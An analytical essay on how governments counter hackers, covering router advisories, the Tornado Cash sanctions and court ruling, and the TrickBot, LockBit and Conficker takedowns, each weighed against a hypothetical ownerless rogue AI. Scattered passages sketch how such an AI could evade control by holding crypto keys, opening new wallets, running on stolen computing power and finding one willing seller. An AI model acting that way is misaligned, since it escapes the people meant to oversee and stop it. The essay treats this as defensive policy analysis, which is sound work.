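On the day of the accusation over Poland, 19 agencies from 13 countries published *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (NSA, 2026), a technical warning about Centre 16. It explains how the unit scans the internet for routers that still accept a default password and makes each one send a copy of its settings, which can contain more passwords, to a server the hackers control. The agencies told network owners to switch off outdated management protocols, change default passwords and install updates.

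The agencies expect their advice to work against other intruders who use the same methods, and China's Salt Typhoon campaign uses many of them. Changing a default password would also keep out an AI that relied on that password. Agencies can also issue warnings before anyone has settled on a culprit. Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre alerted utilities in February 2026, after the Polish attack. That was five months before the formal attribution, when analysts still disagreed about whether the FSB or the GRU was responsible.

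Naming a culprit may make a warning more effective. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in 2020 that network administrators fixed a flaw faster when they heard that a foreign intelligence service was using it. They have far more flaws than they have time to fix, so the news helps them choose which to fix first. News that an AI was exploiting a flaw might have the same effect. But a warning relies on people to act. Two of the flaws Centre 16 exploited in Cisco equipment have been in the public catalogue since 2008 and 2018, and the older one affects only devices that Cisco no longer supports. Securing the routers is up to their owners, who may be anywhere and may not have read the warning.

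Attribution can also clear a suspect. In February 2018, Sandworm attacked computers used for the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and left clues pointing to North Korea. Investigators who recognized the clues as false could rule out the North Koreans before they had enough evidence to charge any Russian. In 2026, the source of one AI intruder was unknown for a week. In a crisis involving an AI, ruling out a suspect could keep one government from retaliating against another that had nothing to do with the attack.

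Investigators can rule out a suspect even if nobody can be blamed, but this can be difficult when the suspect is a state that is skilled at hiding its involvement. The best evidence might be in that state's own computer logs, and investigators would need its cooperation to see them.

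## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that no one could own

In August 2022 the US Treasury put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its core was a set of programs that nobody could alter or switch off, not even the people who wrote them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block those programs, because nobody could own them. But by then far fewer people were using the service, so the sanctions had partly worked even though the programs were not a lawful target.

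### How the service works

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions kept by thousands of independent computers). Users hold their coins, called ether or ETH, in wallets, each with a public address and a private key that works like a password. The addresses carry no names, but anyone who links an address to a person can see every payment that address has made or received.

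Tornado Cash breaks that trail. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ETH, to a pool of identical deposits from other people and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and the pool pays 100 ETH to a new address. If 1,000 people have money in the pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose deposit has come out. The service needs many depositors, because a single depositor would have no privacy.

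The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them money or an instruction. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers launched them in 2019 and could at first change the code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, as Judge Willett (2024) writes in the appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. At least 20 of the contracts became permanently unchangeable.

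People still ran other parts of the service. It had a website, and an organisation of token holders could vote on optional features but had no control over the pools. Middlemen called relayers paid the network's fee on a withdrawal in return for a cut, so the new address did not already need to hold traceable money.

### What the Treasury did

According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), more than $7 billion had been laundered through the service since 2019. The thefts it lists total about $560 million, of which $455 million was stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group in what was then the largest known cryptocurrency theft. The $7 billion may include a good deal of lawful money. One of the users who later sued had donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash, fearing that Russian hackers would trace the gift.

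Sanctions directly affect a target by freezing its property. Once the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds a name to its list, anyone in the United States who holds the target's property must block and report it. The same rule covers the property of any company in which listed parties own at least half.

The ban on dealing with the target works through banks and exchanges that turn the target away to avoid penalties. Foreign banks that knowingly provide the target with significant services can lose their accounts at American banks. A listing can therefore isolate a target that has no property in the United States, as long as the businesses it depends on comply.

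The Treasury said that the ultimate goal of sanctions was to change behaviour, and complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to keep criminals out. The developers could have added checks to the website but no longer to the pools, which would go on accepting North Korean money whatever the Treasury did.

### Why the court said no

Six users sued, and in August 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the government in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*. The users appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and won in November 2024.

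The main statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The government therefore has to show that there is property, that there is a foreign party, and that the party has an interest in the property. The Fifth Circuit decided the case on the question of property alone. A Supreme Court decision earlier in 2024 required the judges to find the best reading of the statute themselves and not simply defer to the Treasury's.

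The statute does not define "property", so Willett turned to dictionaries and Supreme Court cases, which treat property as something a person can own, and ownership as including the right to keep others out. He concluded that the pools were not property because, after the 2020 ceremony, nobody could keep anyone out of them. Even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

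The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The court answered that everything on the regulation's list, from bank deposits to patents, is something people can own. It then considered contracts and services separately.

The Treasury argued that each pool was a contract because it was a standing offer, which a user accepted by making a deposit. The district court had agreed, comparing the pools to a vending machine. Willett objected that a contract needs two parties, and a depositor in Tornado Cash had nobody on the other side. He added that a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can restock it or unplug it.

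To decide whether the pools were services, Willett relied on a legal dictionary that describes a service as a form of human effort. The pools ran without human effort, so he concluded that they were tools for providing a service, not services themselves. This reasoning could matter for AI because a program that does skilled work without human effort might not count as a service either.

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. The court found that the fees came through a separate contract, which people could still change, and went to relayers and some token holders. The comparison also fails because a patent, unlike the pools, has an owner.

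The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could list, or whether it had an interest in anything. The Treasury may still be able to sanction contracts that somebody controls. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns developers that keeping the power to upgrade their code could expose it to OFAC. This gives them a reason to give up control, when a government worried about runaway software should want them to keep it. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology beyond the Treasury's reach, but said that only Congress could change the statute.

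### The delisting and the prosecutions

The Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). On 21 March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, citing "novel legal and policy issues", and argued that this left the court nothing to decide. The users still wanted a judgment, and in April the district judge declared the designation unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it, according to Keely's *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2025).

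Government action hit the people behind Tornado Cash harder than it hit the code. The Treasury had sanctioned Semenov by name in August 2023, and the delisting did not include him, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. Dutch authorities had arrested Pertsev within days of the original sanctions. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

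American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling was little help to the developers because it concerned what the Treasury could block. Criminal law does not require the accused to own the software. Prosecution is easier when a mixer has an operator. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

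### What happened to the service

Every deposit and withdrawal is on the public ledger, so researchers can measure the effect of these sanctions better than that of most others. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared average weekly use of the Ethereum pools before and after the designation, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

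| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) tracked the service on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025 and found that activity on all three fell by more than 90% within a month. This figure is higher than the New York study's partly because the baseline was the busy period just before the sanctions, while the New York study used an average that included the service's early days.

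The two studies also differ on whether the money came back. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools held more on average after the designation than before it, except for the pool that takes deposits of 100 ETH, which held most of the money. Cristodaro and colleagues calculated that the Ethereum pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months, and they saw no revival after the delisting. In both accounts, people used the service much less, but it kept working.

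Neither study had a similar, unsanctioned mixer to compare with Tornado Cash. Pertsev's arrest came in the same week as the designation and could have frightened users by itself. Some users may also have moved their money through channels the researchers could not see. Still, such a large and sudden drop on three blockchains at once is hard to explain without the government's action.

The programs had not changed, so the effect must have come from what people and companies did. The main website went offline. Some exchanges blocked money that had passed through the pools, and major wallet providers disabled access or displayed warnings. As large depositors left, those who stayed had fewer users to hide among, so the service gave them less privacy.

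Block builders were slower to act. Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks, and builders are specialist firms that choose what goes into most of them. For the first year, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. After the district court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped. Brownworth and colleagues think many had been waiting to learn whether the sanctions were lawful.

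By the end of 2023, Titan Builder handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that still went through large builders. The firm had produced about a tenth of all blocks since it started that February. One willing firm was enough to keep the pools usable. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions tended to earn lower fees than others, so the firms that accepted them were probably not doing it for the money.

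The practical effect of sanctions seems to have depended more on whether users and intermediaries obeyed them than on whether anyone owned the target. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Russia, in April 2022. Its average monthly inflows then more than doubled, while Tornado Cash's fell by 68% in the 30 days after its own listing, according to figures from the research company Chainalysis in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Garantex was a business with property and managers, but its customers probably had less to fear from American law than Tornado Cash's users did.

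### Reaching an AI's wallets

If a rogue AI that nobody owns held cryptocurrency, its wallets would in one respect be easier to sanction than Tornado Cash's pools. A person can own ether in a wallet, and whoever has the key can keep others out, so a court following *Van Loon* would probably accept that the ether was property.

The difficulty would come from parts of the statute that the Fifth Circuit did not rule on. An AI is not a foreign country or a national of one, and if nobody owns or controls it, there may be no foreign party with an interest in the coins. If the AI stole them, the victims would still have a claim, but the government would be unlikely to sanction the victims. The threat must also come at least in substantial part from abroad, which would be hard to show for an AI running in a data centre in Virginia.

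A new statute would therefore have to let the government sanction a wallet because of what controls it, without naming an owner or showing a foreign interest. Forfeiture law offers a partial model, since American prosecutors can already bring a case against property without charging anyone. The statute would also have to set a standard of proof, because a wallet run by an AI may look exactly like one run by a person who values privacy.

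Ordinary people would need protection too. Anyone on Ethereum can send coins to anyone else, and Willett noted that under the Tornado Cash sanctions some people risked liability for money they had never agreed to receive. An AI could exploit such a rule by sending small sums to strangers. People whose wallets the government listed by mistake would need a quick way to challenge the listing, and theft victims would need a way to recover their money.

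The statute should also say which businesses must refuse the AI's money. Exchanges are an obvious choice, but it is less clear what to require of builders, or of the people who run the thousands of computers that only keep copies of the ledger. The builders' change in behavior in 2023 suggests that a clear rule would get more cooperation than a vague one. A statute could make the AI's coins harder to spend, but it could not freeze them in a wallet if only the AI had the key.

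Tornado Cash is an imperfect guide to how well this would work. Its pools sat at fixed addresses and did nothing until a user prompted them, whereas an AI could open new wallets faster than officials could list them and look for the one exchange or builder that still accepted its money. The sanctions also hurt Tornado Cash because it needed many users, and many of them had reason to fear the law. An AI that wanted to buy something would need only one willing seller, so the 70% to 90% falls in the use of Tornado Cash probably overstate how much a listing would hinder the AI.

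But unlike the pools, an AI would have running costs. Ethereum's computers store the pools' code indefinitely, and each user pays for the transactions they make. An AI needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. If it rents computing power, a cloud company could shut it down by refusing its money, but if it runs on stolen computing power, financial sanctions might hardly affect it.

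## TrickBot and LockBit: disrupting groups that still had operators

Governments can also attack an intruder's machines directly. The US military reportedly did this in 2020 to TrickBot, a botnet run by Russian-speaking criminals. Police forces did it in 2024 to LockBit, then the world's most active ransomware group. Both groups had servers working again within days. But LockBit lost most of its partners and much of its income, while TrickBot's operators stayed together and eventually shut down the botnet themselves.

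### Why two strategists gave up on deterrence

The American operation followed the doctrine of persistent engagement, which owes much to the researchers Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett. Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Defense Department. Harknett is a political scientist who spent part of 2016 as scholar in residence at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Their *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) proposed the doctrine to replace the deterrence strategy the United States was then following.

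Deterrence succeeds when the other side does nothing, and Harknett thinks this is the wrong goal for an environment in which everyone is always doing something. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), he compared cyberattacks with older weapons. Nobody could defend a city against nuclear bombs, so governments had to persuade their opponents never to use them. Armies can defend against tanks and aircraft, so the balance between attack and defence matters in conventional war. Online, a defender can stop a particular intrusion, but that barely reduces the attacker's capacity to try again.

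The rest of the argument is that because networks are connected, every state is in what Cyber Command calls "constant contact" with its rivals. Software also changes so often that new weaknesses keep appearing and old advantages disappear. A state that waits for an attack before retaliating therefore leaves the initiative to whoever is looking for the next weakness.

Harknett credits Fischerkeller with another distinction relevant to AI. A government using a threat-based strategy assumes it knows who its opponents are, what they intend and where their borders lie. With a capability-based strategy, it starts with the weaknesses on each side that somebody could exploit. A government still has to find the intruder's machines, but it can do much of this work without knowing anyone's intentions.

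Continuous contact is supposed to wear adversaries down. According to *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018), Cyber Command wanted to make American networks more resilient and to confront intruders as close as possible to where their attacks began. It expected many adversaries to move people and money from attack to defence. The doctrine's word for the time and effort they lose is "friction".

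### Bargaining without talking

Fischerkeller and Harknett kept deterrence for armed conflict, where they think it still works. Below that level, they saw an "agreed competition", in which states hack each other constantly but avoid anything that would start a war. The agreement is unwritten, and states are supposed to work out its limits by watching what the others do.

In his work on the Cold War, Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining and wrote that rivals reach understandings "by maneuver, by actions". Each side behaves in a recognisable pattern, so that the other can see which limits it is observing. Suppose the United States disrupted every group that touched its election systems but mostly tolerated ordinary espionage. Other governments might learn the limit without anyone announcing it. Both sides would have to want to avoid a war, though they would not have to trust each other.

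Fischerkeller (2018) warned in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* that a state that keeps losing ground may decide that only an armed attack can reverse its decline, so a state with a lasting advantage has reason to hold back.

*Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) cites the failed agreement between Obama and Xi as evidence that formal negotiation is poorly suited to competition in cyberspace. But that failure does not show that a tacit agreement would have lasted longer.

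Friction works on any intruder who depends on something that takes time to replace, such as a server or a stolen password. Tacit bargaining requires an adversary to notice a pattern in what the United States does, understand it, want to avoid a wider conflict and be able to restrain its own hackers. A government may meet all these conditions. A criminal gang can notice that someone has broken its servers and worry about what comes next, but it has no wider conflict to avoid. Friction at least would not depend on how an AI that nobody owns reasons, since the AI could lose a server without understanding why.

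### The critics

The most common worry is escalation. C4ISRNET asked Harknett whether more American hacking would lead rivals to strike back at the many civilian targets in the United States. Harknett replied that most of the work would be defence and resilience, and that American restraint had been the more dangerous policy because it encouraged others to go further.

Fischerkeller and Harknett found it notable that the risks section of Cyber Command's vision document mentioned the strain on scarce specialists and the likelihood that other countries would accuse the United States of militarising the internet, but not escalation. They still concluded that fears of escalation were unwarranted. They argued that earlier theories of escalation concerned occasional crises, whereas competition in cyberspace is constant.

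An essay in Lawfare objects that three decades of relative calm may not be much of a guide to the next three. As crises between states multiply, online competition might have to "release more geopolitical pressure than it can handle". The objection is fair because both sides of the argument rely on a record that contains no war between major cyber powers.

Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, also in Lawfare, supported persistent engagement but disputed the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. The cases of China and NotPetya support their objection, since governments answered the hacking with criminal charges, sanctions and trade measures. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*, still welcomed their essay as a positive assessment of the strategy.

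A War on the Rocks review of Fischerkeller and Harknett's later book with Emily Goldman of Cyber Command praised its account of why states hack constantly but found its policy advice weaker. Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that states online mostly act by fait accompli, taking what they want and leaving the victim to live with it. On that view, signalling and bargaining explain little of their behaviour, but there is still good reason to obstruct intruders. If the essay is right, obstruction, which is the part of the doctrine that might work on an AI, also accounts for most of the doctrine's effect on states.

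### What Cyber Command did to TrickBot

TrickBot appeared in 2016 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. By 2020 it had infected at least a million computers, and other criminals were renting access from its operators to install ransomware. Chesney (2020) notes in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* that North Korean agents appear to have used TrickBot at least once. It also seems to have given attackers the access they needed for the September 2020 ransomware attack on Universal Health Services, which shut down computers at about 400 hospitals and clinics.

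Machines infected with TrickBot regularly downloaded a settings file that listed the servers they took commands from. On 22 September 2020 somebody with access to TrickBot's servers replaced the address in that file with one that led nowhere. Machines that downloaded the new file could no longer receive commands in the usual way. The same thing happened on 1 October. Somebody also added millions of records of fake victims to the group's database, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020).

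Four unnamed US officials told the Washington Post that Cyber Command was behind the TrickBot disruption. The command declined to comment. If the officials were right, this was the first time Cyber Command was publicly known to have disrupted a group that was neither a state nor an enemy in a war. The officials hoped to distract TrickBot's operators in the weeks before the presidential election, but did not expect to destroy TrickBot.

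The strikes on TrickBot distracted its operators briefly. They had working settings files back within 24 hours of the first strike, according to Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020). The second repair took longer, and they lost an unknown number of infected machines. But they had already installed other tools in the networks they thought most valuable, so they kept access to those networks.

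CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update* (2020) counted almost 10,000 downloads of the altered file. That is about 1% of the million computers TrickBot was thought to have infected, though CrowdStrike could not see every download and some of those computers had presumably been cleaned by then. By mid-October the company was calling the operation a "short-term setback" and had confirmed more than a dozen ransomware cases involving the group since the disruption began.

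Chesney thought the operation might also have been a signal. Cyber Command had shown that it could get inside the group's network, and the operators learned from the leak to the Post who had done it and why. We don't know whether they heeded the warning about the election. Alex Holden, whose company Hold Security was watching the group, reported that some members were talking about making victims pay for their losses, by raising ransom demands from about 10% of a victim's annual revenue to 100% or more.

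### What Microsoft did

Microsoft was working against the same botnet through the courts. It argued that TrickBot infringed its copyright, and a US court let it take over the group's servers at American hosting companies. Microsoft announced the action on 12 October.

The figures in Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) show how quickly each side moved.

| | Found | Disabled by 18 October |
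|---|---|---|
| Servers in use at the start | 69 | 62 |
| Replacements the operators tried to add | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 128 | 120 (94%) |

The operators had tried to replace most of their servers in about a week. Microsoft kept up by returning to court for new orders and by calling hosting companies directly. In some cases it took less than three hours to find a new server, identify the host, settle the legal procedure and have the server disabled. One host acted within six minutes. The seven original servers that survived were household and office devices, such as routers, that the group had infected. Internet providers could not switch these off without cutting off their customers.

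Outside researchers changed their minds about how well the takedown was working. Mark Arena, who ran Intel 471, at first told TechTarget that Microsoft had reached only the group's American servers, a small part of the total. By 20 October his company had found that the newest version of TrickBot could not connect to any of its intended command servers. A few older servers still worked in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan, according to TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* (2020).

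Even then the criminals had alternatives. They were already using BazarLoader, a newer program for getting into networks, and kept installing ransomware with it. The operators of Emotet, another botnet, also began installing TrickBot on machines that Emotet had infected. Microsoft took this reliance on Emotet as a sign that the group was struggling. It probably was, but disruption hurts a group less if it can use somebody else's machines.

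By mid-2021 the TrickBot group had rebuilt much of its operation and was improving the tool it used to watch and control victims' computers. Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft told The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon Tried to Take Down These Hackers. They’re Back* (2021) that the effort to disrupt it had been "absolutely a success", because its purpose was to protect the election. No one has shown that the group planned to interfere with the election, so this success is hard to verify. Microsoft by then saw TrickBot as a continuing job. It was working with internet providers in Brazil and elsewhere in Latin America that went door to door replacing infected routers.

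### How TrickBot ended

The TrickBot botnet shut down on 24 February 2022, sixteen months after the takedown. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) gives two reasons other than a government operation: the malware was old and security software recognised it easily, and the Conti ransomware group had recruited TrickBot's people.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Multiple Foreign Nationals Charged in Connection with Trickbot Malware and Conti Ransomware* describes TrickBot as having been "taken down in 2022", which makes the end sound more like a police success than it was. It was also not quite the end, because Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists TrickBot among the programs whose servers police took down in May 2025.

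The operators outlasted all of their tools, and a leak may have hurt them most. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published several years of Conti's internal chats. The chats described an organisation with more than 100 salaried employees, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Conti broke up within months. The leak was probably not the only cause. Conti had also declared support for the Russian government, so victims' lawyers feared that paying it might violate sanctions.

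Britain and the United States sanctioned seven alleged TrickBot members in February 2023, and more sanctions and criminal charges followed that year. German police later named Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian, as the group's founder and leader, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. In 2023 the authorities had thought he was only a senior member. Investigators therefore took years longer to work out who led TrickBot than Cyber Command had taken to get into its servers.

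### Operation Cronos

LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates and took 20% of each ransom. When US prosecutors charged its alleged leader in 2024, they said LockBit attacks had hit more than 2,500 victims and brought in at least about $500 million in ransoms.

On 19 February 2024, a police notice appeared on LockBit's website. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had led an operation called Cronos with the FBI, Europol and forces from several other countries. The agencies took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people, in Poland and Ukraine. The NCA also obtained LockBit's source code, its records of affiliates and victims, and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files.

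The police then used the website to embarrass its owners. LockBit had posted countdown clocks there, threatening to publish a victim's stolen data when the time ran out. The NCA kept the design and put up clocks counting down to disclosures about LockBit. Affiliates who logged in found a message that the police had their chats and details of their attacks, and might be in touch soon. The NCA also revealed that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave future victims a good reason not to pay.

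LockBit had a new website within five days. Its administrator, who used the name LockBitSupp, admitted to getting lazy about updating the software on the old servers and said the backups were untouched. But the security company Trend Micro found that most of the victims listed on the new site were old ones or victims of other groups.

On 7 May 2024 the police identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the United States offered a reward of up to $10 million. The person behind the LockBitSupp account said the police had the wrong man. Khoroshev has not been arrested, but Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer, that August and extradited him to the United States the following March.

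### Servers or trust

The NCA said in May 2024 that LockBit had 69 active affiliates, down from 194 before the operation, and that its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The NCA was judging its own operation, but Chainalysis later estimated from public blockchain records that ransom payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

Affiliates had stronger reasons to leave LockBit than the loss of 34 servers, which the group replaced in five days. They had trusted LockBit to protect their identities, and the police now had its records. They could also take their skills to a competitor, and some did. Total ransomware payments still fell by about a third in 2024, according to Chainalysis, so other groups do not seem to have taken over all of LockBit's lost business. Better backups and more victims refusing to pay may also have contributed.

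The sanctions on Khoroshev probably mattered too, because they made it legally risky for victims in three countries, and for their insurers, to pay a LockBit ransom. Affiliates work for a share of the ransom, so they have little reason to use the LockBit name if victims are forbidden to pay. The drop that Chainalysis measured came after May, which fits this explanation. But the effects of the naming, the sanctions and the February operation overlap too much for anyone to separate them with confidence.

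LockBit's reputation was also suffering before the police operation. In January 2024, two of the main Russian-language crime forums banned LockBitSupp after a dispute over money with another criminal. Some affiliates might have left anyway. By the NCA's count, 114 of the 194 affiliates had never received a ransom, so a fall in their number overstates the loss of capable hackers.

LockBit kept operating at a lower level. By December 2024 it was selling access to a basic version of its system for $777 to people it would once have screened. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into that system and published thousands of LockBit's negotiation messages, which probably made recruitment harder. LockBit released a fifth version of its ransomware in September 2025. At the end of that year, nearly two years after Cronos, it was attacking new victims and advertising for affiliates, and its alleged leader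 remained free in Russia.

### Measuring a wider takedown

TrickBot and LockBit are single cases, and the people who measured the effects had often taken part in the operations. *Assessing the Aftermath*, which Vu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is a more independent study of "booters". These are websites that let anyone pay for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which knocks a target offline by flooding it with traffic.

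Police seized dozens of booter sites in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. British police also set up fake booters to collect information about some customers and make others nervous. Vu and colleagues examined visits to the sites before and after the seizures, several datasets covering millions of attacks, and forum and chat group posts.

Over half of the sites from the first round came back, typically within a day. All the sites from the second round returned, typically within two days. Web addresses are easy to replace, but the returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, even though they looked much like the old ones. Some of the lost visitors may not have found the new addresses. But people in the forums had also become more doubtful that using booters was safe, and some operators quit.

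The effect on attacks was smaller. The first round cut DDoS attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and the second had little measurable effect. Customers who left one site could find another, and people with their own botnets did not need a booter. A criminal brand like LockBit can therefore collapse without a comparable fall in crime.

### How long takedowns last

| Target | Time until it was working again | What stayed lost |
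|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, September 2020 | 24 hours after the first strike | An unknown number of infected machines |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Days for new spam campaigns, months for a full recovery | Most of the original servers |
| Emotet, January 2021 | About ten months | Its old network of infected machines |
| Booters, December 2022 | Typically one day, for the sites that returned | 80% to 90% of visitors |
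| LockBit, February 2024 | Five days | Most affiliates and much of its income |

Emotet stayed down longest. Police seized its servers and then used its own update system to remove the malware from infected computers, so the operators had nothing to reconnect to. They rebuilt it using computers infected with TrickBot, which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues found installing Emotet for the first time since the takedown. Emotet had helped rebuild TrickBot in the same way a year earlier. If a government takes down only one of these networks, the other may be used to restore it.

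The other groups in the table restored their machines quickly but were slow to win people back. LockBit's affiliates and the booters' customers were free to leave, and many did once they thought the police might know who they were. TrickBot's core members drew salaries and worked in a closed organisation, and when Cyber Command broke their tools without publishing their names, they repaired the tools. The comparison is rough because the groups differed in many other ways, but it suggests that Cronos did more lasting harm by frightening people and cutting off their money than by seizing servers.

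Some of these operations' effects were purely technical. The unlocking keys let victims recover files without paying. Infected computers that no longer received orders could not take part in the next attack, and Microsoft kept most of TrickBot's replacement servers from working for long. A government could expect similar results against an AI that relied on the same kinds of machines. But an AI working alone would have no affiliates to frighten and no customers to lose, so it might never suffer the kind of damage that lasted longest for LockBit. An AI that hired human helpers or rented its tools from criminals would be more vulnerable, because those people could read about a police operation and decide to stop.

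## Conficker and PlugX: malware left running without its operators

Some malware keeps spreading after its operators have left. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that appeared in 2008, was still on nearly a million machines six years later, long after its operators had abandoned it. A version of PlugX, a Chinese spying tool, kept spreading on USB drives after its command server (the computer that sent it commands) had gone offline. These are the closest precedents for an intruder that nobody controls. In both cases, defenders mostly stopped anyone else from sending commands to the infected machines, but removing the malware was much harder.

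### How Conficker got its instructions

Conficker exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared. By one estimate, 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. The worm switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs on each machine it infected.

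In earlier botnets, infected machines usually contacted a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker's author gave every copy a formula that produced 250 new names a day, with endings such as .com and .cn, and each copy tried to contact these names for instructions. The author could reach the infected machines by registering just one of the day's names, while defenders had to block all 250.

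But researchers who analyzed the worm's code could also run the formula and learn the domain names for any future day. They began registering the names first and pointing them at their own servers. Defenders call such a server a sinkhole because it receives the traffic that infected machines would otherwise send to their command server. It can record the internet address of every machine that connects, without sending any instructions back.

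At first the researchers bought the domain names as ordinary customers. With two versions of the worm circulating, they needed 500 names a day, which would have cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm survived, according to CircleID (2009).

### From hundreds of names to 50,000

In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and several organisations that run internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, helped them. Each domain ending, such as .com, has a registry that keeps the master list of its names. Registries could block or reserve Conficker's domain names directly, so nobody had to buy them one at a time.

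The worm's author responded with a new version. Investigators found it on 4 March, and from 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Many of these endings belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

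The longer list made small mistakes much more dangerous. If defenders missed one name in every 10,000, they would miss about one every 40 days with 250 names a day, but five every day with 50,000. The malware's author would need to find only one of them.

Cooperation was voluntary and uneven. *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) reported that 32% of the national registries surveyed had blocked the worm's domain names or registered them for researchers, and 46% had set up monitoring. Some of the others may not have been on the worm's list. Most registries had heard about the problem from ICANN, and none got information from national authorities.

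The group mostly kept the worm's operators out. But according to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), the group made small errors twice in March, which let the operators update some of the machines. Nearly a million machines moved to the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, a route no registry could block. On 9 April the operators installed a program, probably by this route, that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people paid. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, the program removed itself that May but left the rest of the worm in place.

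Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to arrests. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus scheme. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reported that the working group still counted its inability to attribute the worm to a person or group among its main failures. The group had blocked the domains without knowing who was behind the worm. It is less clear that the blocking made the operators give up, since the fake antivirus scheme had also drawn more police attention to them.

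### Six years of cleaning up

The sinkholes kept recording calls from infected machines, which let Asghari and colleagues measure how quickly people in 62 countries cleaned them between February 2009 and September 2014. Machines were hard to count because their internet addresses changed. A typical home connection in Germany got a new address every day, so a weekly count could include the same computer seven times. The researchers therefore used the average number of addresses seen per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but makes comparisons between countries fairer.

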